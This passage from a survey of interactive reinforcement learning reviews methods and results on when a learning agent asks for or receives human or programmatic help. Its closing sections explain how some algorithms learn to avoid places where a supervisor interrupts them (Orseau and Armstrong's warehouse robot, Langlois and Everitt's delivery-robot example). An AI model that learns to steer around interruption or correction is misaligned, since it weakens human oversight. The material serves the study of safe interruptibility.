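where f is 1 if the squared difference between the two actions is above a limit ε, and 0 otherwise. The first term pulls the score of the teacher's action towards −1. The second pulls the score of the student's action towards +1, but only if the student differs noticeably from the teacher. AIM sets ε to the average squared difference between the student's and teacher's actions in the stored steps, and uses the same limit to decide when to return control.

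Suppose the teacher steers 0.2 to avoid a traffic cone, the student would steer −0.3, and ε is 0.1. The squared difference is 0.25, so f is 1 and training raises the score of the student's action. Once the student has learned to steer 0.1, the squared difference is 0.01, so the second term disappears. The new action's score should also be low, because the action is close to the teacher's, which has a target of −1.

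These labels exist only for states where the teacher acted. AIM therefore adds a second loss, the Q-learning update without a reward, which moves the score of every stored step towards γ times the highest score in the next state. This loss passes high scores back to earlier steps, so the student can ask for help before it reaches the cone. Without it, the success rate in the driving task fell from 82% to 57%.

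Cai and colleagues attribute the fall in requests to the scores, which move towards −1 as the student comes to agree with the teacher. But AIM sets the threshold β so that 5% of the states the student has visited score above it, so β falls along with the scores. Requests become rarer only if the student's new states score lower than the highest-scoring 5% of its stored ones. Requests did become rarer in a small test on a road with cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 steps, AIM requested help only near the obstacles, and after 4,000 it no longer needed any. ThriftyDAgger asked for help along most of the straight road for the first 2,000 steps and was still asking near the obstacles after 4,000.

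The main comparison used two tasks: driving in heavy traffic on roads the student had not seen in training, and opening doors to reach a goal in a grid of four rooms. The teacher was limited to 2,000 steps per student. For HG-DAgger and PVP, another teacher-initiated method, every step counted toward the limit because the teacher had to watch them all. For methods in which the student asks for help, only the steps the teacher controlled counted.

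| Method | Who starts a takeover | Success in traffic | Success in the four rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Nobody | 33% | 1% |
| HG-DAgger | Teacher | 61% | 20% |
| PVP | Teacher | 62% | 34% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | Student | 60% | 38% |
| ThriftyDAgger | Student | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | Student, after the first attempts | 82% | 63% |
| The teacher itself | | 84% | 78% |

In traffic, the teacher drove for 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's, so AIM's advantage there came from asking at more useful moments rather than less often. In the four rooms, AIM also asked less often, using 400 teacher steps while ThriftyDAgger used all 2,000.

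Counting steps in this way treats watching and driving as equally tiring, which favours AIM if a person finds driving harder. The teacher was also a program, trained for 20 million steps, that could always take over immediately and choose a suitable action. A person called away from other work needs a few seconds to understand the situation, which may be too long in traffic. AIM also makes the student ask for help whenever its actions clearly differ from the teacher's, so a student that finds an equally good or better route will keep asking for help with it.

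### Asking when progress stalls

A student can also decide when to ask for help by watching its results. In Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025), *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, the SPARQ method measures progress by the student's return or its distance from the goal. It requests a corrective action if progress has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. Each request uses part of a fixed budget and starts a waiting period during which the student can't ask again.

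As a starting point, they recommend a patience of one to two typical episodes before asking, and a waiting period that keeps the average number of requests within the budget. This makes the student slow to react. The robot may repeat the same error many times before the student has gone an entire episode without improving. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but a robot arm pressing against a connector needs a faster trigger.

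The evidence for SPARQ comes from one simulated task, in which a robot arm had to pick up a cube. After 50,000 steps, students with SPARQ succeeded every time and had used 13.2% of their budget. Students that asked at every opportunity did equally well but used 26.6%, while students without help succeeded 61% of the time. Students that asked at random also succeeded every time, and used 12.6%. Muraleedharan and Anamika J H explain that the task was simple enough for help to be useful at almost any time. SPARQ spread its requests more evenly, which could matter to a person answering them, but the experiment gives no evidence that asking when progress stalls is better than asking at random.

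### When the system answers its own request

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic correction to HIL-SERL. The system detects when the robot's progress stalls, takes control from the student, and moves the arm back to a more promising position. A person stands by for cases the system can't handle.

The system first learns a value V for each moment of an attempt. In recordings of successful attempts, the target for V rises evenly from 0 at the first step to 1 at the last. In failed attempts, it stays at 0. A low value alone doesn't trigger a correction, because a robot that is adjusting its grip often passes through low-value states on the way to success. The trigger looks at the last eight changes in V and computes

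R = (1 − V) × Σ 0.9ⁱ × (0.005 − ΔVᵢ)

where ΔV₀ is the latest change, ΔV₁ the one before it, and so on up to ΔV₇. The number 0.005 is the expected progress per step. Suppose V is 0.4. If it has been rising by 0.02 per step, R is about −0.05. If it has been flat, R is about 0.02, and if it has been falling by 0.02 per step, R is about 0.09. The factor 1 − V reduces the risk near the end of the task. A network learns to predict R, and the system intervenes when a score based on the prediction crosses a threshold.

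The system searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries for the task to decide where to go. Each entry records a state from which the robot recovered and a better state it reached later in the same attempt. The system finds the entry most like the current situation, and a separate policy moves the arm towards that entry's better state, eight actions at a time. The student learns from these corrections as well.

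Deng and colleagues tested the system on five tasks with a real robot arm. Human control is the share of training steps in which a person operated the robot.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success with UniIntervene | Human control, HIL-SERL | Human control with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an eggplant among other objects | 90% | 95% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Inserting a flexible tube | 60% | 70% | 30.2% | 15.8% |
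| Inserting a memory module | 85% | 95% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 85% | 90% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| Folding a towel | 85% | 90% | 49.8% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

The reported 8.6% gain in success is relative to the baseline's 81%. That means 88 successes in 100 instead of 81, and with 20 test attempts per task, luck could account for the difference. The reduction in human control is much larger and appears in every task. But the person has more work before training, because someone has to collect successful and failed attempts from which the system can learn V and fill its memory. The memory may also be little help with a kind of failure it doesn't contain.

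### UniIntervene++: when to hand control back

UniIntervene learns when to intervene before the student begins training, and its rules stay fixed after that. A student that has improved may no longer need the same help. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, replaced the fixed trigger with a scheduler that learns during training. It chooses among three controllers:

- the student's current policy;
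- a correction that steers the arm back towards a recorded successful path;
- a program, called CodePolicy, that follows a plan for the task using estimated object positions and ready-made movements such as opening the gripper.

The scheduler learns a Q-value for each controller. Its reward is the task reward minus a penalty for using either form of assistance and for keeping any controller running too long. At intervals, it leaves the student in control for a trial period, because if it used only the Q-values, it might keep choosing a reliable helper and never detect that the student had improved. The trials become longer if the student makes enough progress along the recorded path in several trials in a row, and shorter if it strays too far or a person has to stop it.

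In five tasks, three of them also in the earlier study, UniIntervene++ succeeded in 89.67% of attempts, and people controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps. HIL-SERL and the original UniIntervene both succeeded in 83.67% of attempts, so UniIntervene lost its earlier lead in success, but people still controlled the robot for less of the training (18.84% of steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL). HIL-SERL's human-control figure for wiping a whiteboard rose from 30.5% in the first study to 63.1% in the second, although the two studies share several authors and used the same type of robot. A human-control figure from one study is therefore a poor guide to how much another operator will have to do.

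The student shared control with the two helpers and the person, who together controlled 56.04% of the steps, so the figure of 0.77% doesn't mean that the student learned almost alone. In the ring-transfer task, the student's share of control rose from 35.78% to 90.51% during training, as its success rate without assistance rose from zero to 88.33%.

Lin and colleagues tested removing CodePolicy in two tasks, transferring a ring and folding a towel, and the student never succeeded at either without it. A person therefore has to supply movements and plans that suit each task, which moves much of the operator's work into preparation. In the ring task, when the gripper missed the ring, AutoSERL returned the arm to the path recorded in its single demonstration and carried on without the ring, whereas CodePolicy opened the gripper and tried again.

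### Weighing advice against its price

Every trigger so far measures the student's condition. A student could instead estimate how much an answer would improve what it does next, and ask only if the improvement justifies the request. Shihab, Swaqeeb and Al Ahsan (2026), in *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating*, argue that uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure. A student in a new state doesn't need advice if every plausible estimate favours the same action, but it may need advice in a familiar state if a small change in its estimates could reverse an important decision.

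Their student asks if

predicted gain − margin for error ≥ cost of asking

To calculate the gain, the student predicts the possible answers and works out what it would do after each one. Suppose it predicts a 0.8 probability of a useful answer, which would raise its return by 10, and a 0.2 probability of an answer it can't use. The predicted gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8. If the margin is 3 and the penalty for asking is 4, the student asks, because 8 − 3 is more than 4. If its predictions have been less accurate and the margin is 5, it doesn't ask, because 8 − 5 is less than 4.

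The student decides separately whether to follow the answer. It keeps a lower and an upper estimate of each action's value, and follows the advice only if the lower estimate for the recommended action comes within a set tolerance of the highest upper estimate for any action. The recommended action must also look at least as good as the student's own choice. The student can therefore use up a request on a bad answer without changing its behaviour.

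The adviser in the experiments was a language model, Qwen2.5, in two sizes. Students had to find objects in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, and each trained for 60 episodes. The table gives results with the smaller adviser, averaged over 20 runs.

| When the student asked | Return, first task | Requests | Return, second task | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.093 | 0 | 0.124 | 0 |
| Always | 0.056 | 3,408 | 0.054 | 3,413 |
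| When uncertain | 0.087 | 557 | 0.111 | 585 |
| When the predicted gain was worth the cost | 0.122 | 75 | 0.116 | 59 |

Asking all the time made students worse, because the adviser was often wrong and its advice replaced the decisions of a student that was improving. The value-based rule helped in the first task with 98% fewer requests. In the second task it didn't help, but the student kept asking.

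Shihab and colleagues also tested whether the rule picked good moments or just kept the number of requests low. They gave other students the same number of requests, either at random times or as early as possible. The value-based rule beat random timing in only one of four comparisons, and it never significantly beat asking early. In this experiment, using a fixed number of requests early would have worked about as well as predicting the gains from advice. The rule's benefit over never asking faded with longer training and was no longer significant after 500 episodes.

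The margin for error that satisfies Shihab and colleagues' theorem was about 2.14, far larger than any gain available in these tasks, so a student using it never asked for help. The useful results came from a smaller margin based on measured errors, which the theorem doesn't cover. Raising the penalty for asking from 0 to 0.01 reduced requests in the first task from 4.16 to 0.56 per episode, and at 0.05 they stopped. The designer can therefore use the penalty to control how often the student interrupts, and language-model agents that question their users after deployment need a similar control.

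### Choosing which behaviours to compare

When people give feedback as preferences, the system asks them to compare two stretches of behaviour, and it has to choose which two to show. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained several reward models on the comparisons collected so far. From many candidate pairs, they then selected those for which the models' predictions varied most.

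Suppose three reward models estimate the probability that a person will prefer the first clip to the second:

- For one pair, they predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The variance is about 0.11, so the system shows this pair.
- For another, all three predict 0.5. The variance is zero, so the system leaves it out.

The second pair is like a case where every copy agrees that the gap between Q-values is small. A person would probably find the two clips about equally good, and the models would learn little from the answer. In some of the tasks, however, Christiano and colleagues found that selecting pairs by disagreement gave worse results than selecting them at random.

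With a language model, the two behaviours are usually answers to the same prompt, and the system can generate as many as it needs. It can sample several answers from the current model, score them with several reward models, and send people the pairs on which the scores disagree most. It may also favour pairs in which either answer could be the best one, because learning which of two poor answers is worse does little to improve a model that would rarely give either. As the model changes during training, old comparisons gradually become less relevant, so the system needs new ones based on the model's current answers. A person answering these questions can safely take a break between them, unlike a driver called to a moving car.

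### A guarantee, and what it assumes

None of these triggers guarantees that the student will ask for help before it does something irreversible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when such a guarantee is possible. In their model, a catastrophe is any harm that nobody can repair. At each step the student observes an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The student never observes an action's probability of avoiding catastrophe.

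The student's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances of avoiding it on each step. A low average risk is not enough, because even if every step is 99.9% safe, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the difference between the student's product and the mentor's. They want both the regret and the share of steps on which the student asks for help to approach zero as the number of steps T grows.

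Their first result is that, in general, any student that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps can face a task in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions and makes the right action in each region independent of the others. A student that rarely asks will never have asked in most regions, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough steps the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls towards zero.

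Further assumptions rule out such tasks:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy, which doesn't have to be the best one.
- The mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. The possible loss in safety is at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a student could learn if mistakes were harmless. Mathematicians measure how hard a class is to learn by its Littlestone dimension or its VC dimension. The first must be finite, or the second must be finite and the inputs must not concentrate too heavily on particular points.

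The algorithm that achieves the guarantee asks at random on a small share of steps and uses the answers to learn which policies in the class match the mentor's. At other times it picks a policy, favoring those that have matched well, and asks unless the mentor has already recommended that policy's action for a nearby input. This resembles Ask Unfamiliar, but having visited a state before isn't enough to skip asking, because a student that has passed a staircase many times without asking doesn't know whether it was safe or lucky.

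If the input has n dimensions, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of requests is at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to constants and logarithms. Over a million steps, this gives a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 requests with one dimension, and a regret of about 0.52 and 720,000 requests with ten. These are worst-case limits, and a particular task may be much easier. For a robot that sees through a camera, though, the input has so many dimensions that the limits are too loose to be of much use over any training period a person could supervise.

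Low regret also only means that the student is nearly as safe as its mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build the application if no one can supply a mentor who is almost always safe.

The first guarantee concerns only safety, and a robot that never moves might satisfy it. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to students that also have to earn reward. It covers tasks in which some actions permanently cut off parts of the world and nobody resets the student to its starting point. Such a task can be hopeless without a mentor. If one of two untried doors leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, the student can't find out which is which without risking low reward forever. With a mentor, and under assumptions similar to those of the first guarantee,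 the average reward per step that the student loses relative to the mentor approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

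## Sharing the decision between teacher and student

A teacher who decides when to help has to watch every step, and a student that decides when to ask relies on estimates that may be wrong. Sharing the decision uses the judgement of both. Some designs give help only when both agree, which saves the teacher's attention. Others let either one start the interaction, which catches more mistakes but saves less attention.

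### The student calls and the teacher decides

Amir and colleagues designed a rule that requires agreement. They tried several pairs of rules, and the best one combined Ask Important for the student with mistake correcting for the teacher:

1. If the gap between the student's Q-values is above 50, it calls the teacher and announces the action it intends to take.
2. If the teacher's own gap is above 200 and it would take a different action, it recommends that action.
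3. After giving advice, the teacher keeps watching until the student no longer needs any. It then looks away until the next call.

The third step is there because a teacher who has just studied the situation can judge the next few states better than the student can. It also lets the teacher switch attention less often.

Suppose the student from the earlier examples passes through states A, B and C in that order. Left is the best action in all three.

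| State | Student's gap | Intended action | Teacher's gap | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | Up | 300 | The student calls, and the teacher recommends left |
| B | 80 | Left | 50 | The teacher looks but gives no advice |
| C | 10 | Up | 300 | The student doesn't call, goes up and loses 300 |

A student that calls too often wastes some of the teacher's attention, but the teacher can ignore a needless call, as in B. If the student calls too rarely, it makes mistakes the teacher could have prevented. The order of states also matters, because if C had come straight after A, the teacher would still have been watching and would have corrected the student there too.

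### What the rule saved in Pac-Man

Amir and colleagues tested the rule in Pac-Man, with a fully trained program as the teacher. The student learned with a version of Sarsa and used the 7 engineered features of Torrey and Taylor. It played 100 games alone before the teaching began. After every 100 games of training, the researchers measured its average score over 30 test games. They repeated the experiment 30 times.

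The first comparison was between the rules in which only one side decides. After 200 games with the teacher, students under mistake correcting scored 3,056 points on average, compared with 2,688 under the next best rule. The remaining rules all beat learning alone, with no significant differences between them. But mistake correcting required the teacher to look at 72,382 states, while the most demanding of the student's triggers, Ask Unfamiliar, required 6,359.

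Students under the two-step rule learned as well as those under mistake correcting. They scored 18.5 points higher on average, a difference that was statistically significant but too small to matter. The two-step rule saved a modest amount of attention, and the teaching lasted longer.

| | Mistake correcting | Two-step rule |
|---|---|---|
| States the teacher looked at | 72,382 | 64,711 |
| Games until the advice ran out | 90 | 140 |
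| Average looks per game | 804 | 462 |

One passage in the paper gives the teaching period under mistake correcting as 50 games instead of 90. The 50 is probably the difference between the two rules (140 minus 90), because another passage mentions a gap of that size.

The student called on the teacher in about half of all states until the advice ran out. A program can stop monitoring the student between calls, but a person who has to check every second move of a fast game saves little effort over watching the whole game.

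### When a longer session is worth it

The two-step rule reduced the number of states the teacher looked at by 7,671 but added 50 games. That is about 153 fewer states for each additional game, so the rule is worthwhile only if being available for a game is less of a burden on the teacher than looking at 153 states.

Under mistake correcting, the teacher looks at every state, so a game contained about 800 states on average, and 153 looks amount to roughly a fifth of a game. Being on call for an hour would therefore have to be less burdensome than watching continuously for about 11 minutes. That is likely for someone sitting in a self-driving car anyway, but not for an expert who has travelled to a laboratory to teach a robot.

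The trade-off shifts toward the two-step rule if the student starts with more experience. When the student had played 300 games alone instead of 100, the rule required 92,163 fewer looks than mistake correcting and only 10 more games. That saves over 9,000 looks per additional game. Since a game lasts at most 2,000 steps, even a teacher who found waiting as tiring as watching would benefit. A more experienced student has better Q-values, so its calls identify important states more accurately. However, it also has less left to learn, and advice improved its score less.

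A designer could therefore let the student practise in a simulator, or learn from demonstrations, before asking a person to be on call.

### Which states the student should call about

Amir and colleagues tested whether the student's calls carried any information by replacing them with random calls at the same average rate, a probability of 0.5 in each state. Students that called at random learned less, and the teacher had to look at more states over a longer period, so a beginner's judgment of which states are important is better than chance, though inaccurate.

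Calling the teacher based on uncertainty or unfamiliarity worked worse than calling at random, but better than having no advice. The teacher gave advice only in important states, and the student rarely called in those states when using these triggers. With Ask Uncertain, the student calls when its gap is small, while the teacher gives advice only when it finds a large one. The teacher therefore declined most calls, so its advice budget lasted a long time but didn't help the student much. When the student and teacher share the decision, the student's trigger and the teacher's rule have to select the same kind of state.

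Amir and colleagues expect that in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, uncertainty or unfamiliarity would work better than importance. The teacher would also need a different reason for giving advice in such tasks.

They also tested students that had played 150 games in a version without power pellets, which let Pac-Man eat the ghosts for a short time. When the pellets appeared, students without a teacher did not improve, because they had already learned to give little weight to the features that describe them. Students with a teacher improved quickly. Ask Important was still the best trigger, but Ask Unfamiliar did relatively better than before, probably because states near a power pellet were new to the student. A robot that has practised in a simulator could have the same problem if the simulator lacks doors or stairs.

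When students announced their intended actions, they learned faster under both the two-step and teacher-initiated rules, but the teacher had to look at more states because its advice lasted longer. A person supervising a robot would need a display of what the robot is about to do and enough time to read it.

### Calling a person who has other work

The teachers in these experiments were programs, which don't benefit from being free to do something else, so the experiments can't show whether calls make a person's job easier. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, tested this with 20 people who supervised a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area. When the robot got stuck, they could place a waypoint on a map to guide it. They also had to check a stream of images in which the robot had detected objects. The robot didn't learn to navigate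 better during the study, so the results concern the timing of calls, not what a student learns from the answers.

Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one session the robot never called. In another it called if it had moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned policy decided when to call. In every session, the person decided whether to intervene.

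Jiang and colleagues trained the calling policy on 134 simulated explorations. It earned 1 for a step on which the explored area grew and lost 1 for a step on which it didn't. If the robot called, a person helped and the area then grew by Δ square metres, the policy earned

1 + 10 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

A gain of 2 square metres gave a reward of about 9.8, and help that led to no progress gave −1. If nobody responded, the reward for calling was +1 if the robot stayed stuck and −1 if it got moving by itself. The same network also learned to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how useful help would be. In the test sessions, the robot called mostly when the network predicted little progress without help and a good result with it.

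| | No calls | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored, square metres | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Calls per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Calls that led to help and then progress | None | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (lower is better) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People found the work hardest when the robot never called, because they had to keep checking it while they looked at images. Several said the calls were most useful when they were busy with the other task. The learned policy did better than the thresholds with fewer interruptions, but people didn't trust the robot more or rate its calls as significantly more useful.

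A weakness of the reward is that it attributes all progress after a call to the person, including progress the robot would have made alone. Jiang and colleagues checked this in simulation by replaying 40 situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so most calls of this kind were probably worthwhile. Most participants were novices, and an experienced operator might need fewer calls.

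### Letting either side start

If the student has to call before the teacher can act, nobody corrects the mistakes that the student doesn't see coming. Chernova and Veloso (2009), in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, let the teacher step in without a call. Their student imitates the teacher and receives no reward, so it has no Q-values. It pauses and asks for a demonstration in two situations:

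- The nearest state with a demonstration is more than three times as far away as is usual between neighbouring demonstrations.
- The student's confidence in its chosen action is below a threshold.

The student sets the threshold by testing itself on demonstrations it has not trained on and averaging its confidence on the ones it gets wrong. If it gets three wrong, with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the threshold is 0.7. It calculates a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, because it may be reliable at telling some actions apart but not others.

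When the student acts without asking, the teacher can correct it afterwards. The system attaches the correction to the state in which the student made its choice. For example, if a car has driven too close to the one ahead, the teacher can show that it should have changed lanes a moment earlier.

Chernova and Veloso compared five ways of collecting demonstrations in a simulated car on a busy motorway. The car drove faster than the rest of the traffic and could only stay in its lane or move left or right. All five began with the same 300 demonstrations, which the table includes.

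| Who chose the demonstrations | Number needed | Time in contact with another car in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, without corrections afterwards | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Student, with one fixed threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Student, with adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
| Teacher, only by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Student's requests and teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The student was better than the teacher at finding situations where it needed an example. But only corrections, not the student's requests, eliminated the last collisions, which typically happened when the student confidently merged too close to another car.

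Corrections alone also produced a perfect final test, with 156 fewer demonstrations than the combined method. However, the teacher could correct the student only after it made a mistake, and the student had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. The combined method therefore prevented 90 collisions with fewer than two extra demonstrations for each, which would be well worth it with a real car.

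In the combined method, the student's requests produced 83% of all demonstrations, most of them early in training. By the end, the student was confident nearly everywhere, and 73% of the last 100 demonstrations were corrections by the teacher. A teacher who stops watching when the requests stop would miss the chance to make these corrections.

These figures come from a single teacher, who was one of the researchers. The method also assumes that the student can safely pause while it waits for an answer. The simulator stopped during requests, but traffic on a real motorway would keep moving.

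### Who ends the help

A joint design must also specify when the help stops. In the two-step rule, the teacher decides. In Chernova and Veloso's method, the teacher demonstrates one action per request, and the student then checks its confidence again. Cai and colleagues let the student decide, and it takes back control once it agrees with the teacher.

*BlenDAgger* (2026) avoids the handover by blending the person's corrections with the student's actions. This could make small corrections easier, but the person no longer sees the full effect of their own movement. Kelly and colleagues warned that drivers overcorrect when a car doesn't do what they tell it to, so a designer should check whether blending has the same effect.

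### Students that teach each other

When several programs learn a task together, none of them may be an expert, but each may know something the others don't. da Silva, Glatt and Costa, in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent act as both student and teacher, with one budget for asking and another for giving advice. *Cautiously-Optimistic Knowledge Sharing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) sets out their two probabilities. An agent that has visited a state n times asks for advice there with probability

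(1 + v_a)^(−√n)

and an agent that receives the request answers with probability

1 − (1 + v_g)^(−√n × I(s))

In the second formula, n is the number of times the adviser has visited the state, and I(s) is the state's importance according to the adviser's Q-values. The designer chooses v_a and v_g. If v_a is 0.5, an agent always asks in a new state, but it asks only 44% of the time after four visits and 13% of the time after 25. If v_g is 0.01, an adviser with 25 visits answers 39% of the time when the importance is 10 but only 5% of the time when it is 1. An agent that receives several answers follows the majority.

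The adviser can therefore decline to advise if it lacks experience or if the state is unimportant. Visit counts don't work in large tasks, where exact states rarely recur. *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) replaces them with the prediction error of a neural network, which tends to be small only in states like those the adviser has already seen. A human teacher could likewise decline to answer when unsure.

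In *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues, 2018), agents learn when to ask for advice and what to advise. The method, LeCTR, gives each agent one policy for the task, one for deciding whether to ask, and one for deciding which action, if any, to recommend. The asking policy uses the student's observation and Q-values, and the advising policy uses these plus the adviser's own Q-values for the student's situation.

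Training alternates between two phases. The agents first learn the task from scratch, using their current policies for asking and advising. They then improve those policies based on how much the advice helped the student learn.

The choice of reward for advisers affects how well students perform on their own. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried rewarding advisers with the task reward that followed their advice. The advisers learned to dictate the best action every time, so scores rose during advising, but the students performed poorly by themselves afterwards. The most successful reward was 1 if the student's estimate of its own future reward rose above a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

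The table gives final scores in three small games for two agents. In Hallway and Room, the agents have to reach opposite goals, and each can see only its own position.

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Ask Important | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Mistake correcting | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Method of da Silva and colleagues | 1.88 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
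| LeCTR | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Several advising rules did worse than no advice. Under the older rules, an expert teacher always recommended the action it would have taken, which can keep a teammate from discovering that the team does better when the two act differently. LeCTR's advisers could recommend exploratory actions instead. When agents were penalized for each piece of advice, one agent took the lead in Hallway and the other mostly stopped advising.

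The comparison did not include the two-step rule of Amir and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether learned advising would beat that rule. LeCTR would be impractical with a person as the teacher, because students have to restart from scratch many times while the advising policies improve. A designer could train the student's asking policy with simulated teachers first, as Jiang and colleagues did for their robot. Omidshafiei and colleagues found some evidence that such policies transfer, since policies trained on one version of Room also sped up learning on a rearranged version.

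### How much sharing can save in theory

The clearest guarantees for shared initiative come from classification, where a student learns to sort examples into categories. An active learner chooses which examples to ask about. *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2011) points out that such a student can never learn faster than one with a perfect teacher, who knows the answer and picks the most informative examples.

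Suppose 1,024 points lie in a row, negative up to some threshold and positive after it. An active learner requests the label of the middle point, discards the half that can't contain the threshold, and repeats this about ten times. If the threshold lies between points 700 and 701, a perfect teacher can show the student where it is by labeling just those two points.

In general, when an active learner has finished, its questions and their answers are enough to identify the right rule. So if TD is the size of the smallest set of examples that identifies the rule, and AL is the number of questions the active learner needs, then TD ≤ AL.

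Few teachers are perfect, however. Suh, Zhu and Amershi (2016), in *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training*, analysed a scheme in which the teacher can offer up to TD examples, after which the student asks questions until it has learned the rule. Even if the teacher's examples are useless, the total is at most

TD + AL ≤ 2AL

In the row of points, a teacher who wastes both turns labeling points 1 and 1,024 adds two labels to the ten or so the student asks for. If the student couldn't ask questions, a poor teacher could keep giving labels indefinitely or stop before the student had learned the rule.

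A teacher doesn't have to be perfect to save a lot of work. If the positive points form a single short stretch that covers 1% of a line, an active learner may have to ask up to 200 questions before it finds a positive point. One example from the teacher removes that search. Similarly, a robot that has never come across a staircase has no reason to ask about one.

These bounds don't apply directly to reinforcement learning because they assume correct answers and a student that can ask about any example. A robot can ask only about situations it reaches, and a wrong action on the way may do damage.

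Suh and colleagues also tested the scheme with 481 online workers, who taught a program which car prices they would accept. One task had a maximum price, and the other had a minimum and a maximum. These results exclude anyone who gave a wrong label or received instruction in how to teach.

| | Maximum price | Price range |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a perfect teacher needs | 2 | 4 |
| Labels when the student asks every question | 14 | 26 |
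| Average labels with shared initiative | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| People who stopped too early when they chose every example | 39.5% | 59.5% |

Sharing the initiative halved the number of labels and ensured that every student learned the rule. But fewer labels don't necessarily mean less work. People answered 17.3 of the student's questions per minute but produced only 2.8 labels per minute when they had to think of the examples themselves. The average session took 63 seconds when the student asked and 56.5 seconds when the person chose, although many of the people who chose stopped too early. People also mislabelled examples more often when answering questions (4%) than when choosing their own examples (2.2%), possibly because they paid less attention to examples they had not chosen.

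## What the student learns from being overruled

After a takeover, whoever started it, the student's experience includes actions that someone else chose. The student may learn the wrong lessons from this experience, such as to avoid places where a supervisor (a teacher who can block or replace its actions) tends to step in, to rely on being rescued, or to repeat a mistake that a person later corrected.

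*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or bring boxes in from outside. Bringing boxes in is more important, so it earns a bigger reward. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from going outside, so it may learn to stay in and sort boxes, which the designer didn't intend.

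### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, worked out which algorithms learn this kind of lesson. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function to the usual description of a task:

P_A(a | π, s)

This is the probability that the robot executes action a in state s when the student's policy is π. Without a supervisor, it equals the probability that the student chooses a. A supervisor can make it depend on the student's whole policy, so the model covers a supervisor who first tests the student in a simulator. The model also covers worn motors and other faults that change actions.

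In an ordinary task, the usual definitions of the best policy agree. They can disagree once someone changes the student's actions:

- Reward maximisation looks for the policy with the highest average return while the supervisor is active. Evolution strategies do this by trying out variations of a whole policy and keeping those that score well. The student adapts to the supervisor in whatever way raises its score.
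- Q-learning looks for Q-values that equal the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state. P_A appears nowhere in this condition, so the solution is the best policy for the same task without a supervisor.
- Sarsa uses the value of one next action instead of the highest value, and the designer has to decide which action that is. If it is the action the student chose, Sarsa ends up with the same policy as Q-learning. If it is the action the robot executed, the student takes account of what the supervisor will do later, but not of what the supervisor will do to its present action.

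Langlois and Everitt call the two versions Virtual Sarsa (chosen action) and Empirical Sarsa (executed action).

### Two routes, one of them supervised

Suppose a delivery robot can take a direct route worth 10 or a detour worth 8. The direct route passes a doorway where a supervisor stops the robot half the time, and a stopped attempt earns 0. The detour avoids the supervisor. Rewards are not discounted.

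At the doorway, the student always chooses to go on, but the supervisor sometimes makes the robot stop. If the system records the executed action, the student learns that going on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. The methods then differ in what they pass back to the start of the route:

| Method | What it uses at the doorway | Value of the direct route | Value of the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
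| Q-learning | The higher of 10 and 0 | 10 | 8 | Direct |
| Virtual Sarsa | The chosen action, going on | 10 | 8 | Direct |
| Empirical Sarsa | 10 half the time, 0 half the time | 5 | 8 | Detour |
| Reward maximisation | The average result of the whole route | 5 | 8 | Detour |

The last two methods switch to the detour once the supervisor stops the robot more than 20% of the time, because 80% of 10 is 8.

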